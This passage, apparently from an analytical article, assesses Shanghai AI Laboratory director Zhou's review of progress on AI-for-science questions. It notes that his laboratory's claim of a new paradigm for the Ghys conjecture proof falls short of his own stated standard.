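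In September 2026 Zhou, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reviewed six questions about AI in science that he had posed a year earlier. He saw faster progress on three of them, which concern the use of language models, work across disciplines and the checking of results. He said the way of doing things had changed in all three. Progress was slower on the deeper questions, including whether AI can lead to new sciences, with partial results but no paradigm-level breakthrough that would create a new discipline.

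Zhou values changes in the way people work. He argued that Thomas Edison's greatest achievement was the laboratory at Menlo Park, where specialists from several fields ran experiments side by side, and that the light bulb was a by-product. An institute that sees its platform as its main product could also call PackingStar a by-product. But Menlo Park earned its reputation through a long series of inventions, and NovaInspire has not yet produced a comparable series.

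The proof of the Ghys conjecture also falls short of the standard Zhou set in September for a paradigm-level breakthrough, because it answers a question within an established branch of mathematics. His own laboratory presented the proof as demonstrating a new paradigm a month after he set that standard.
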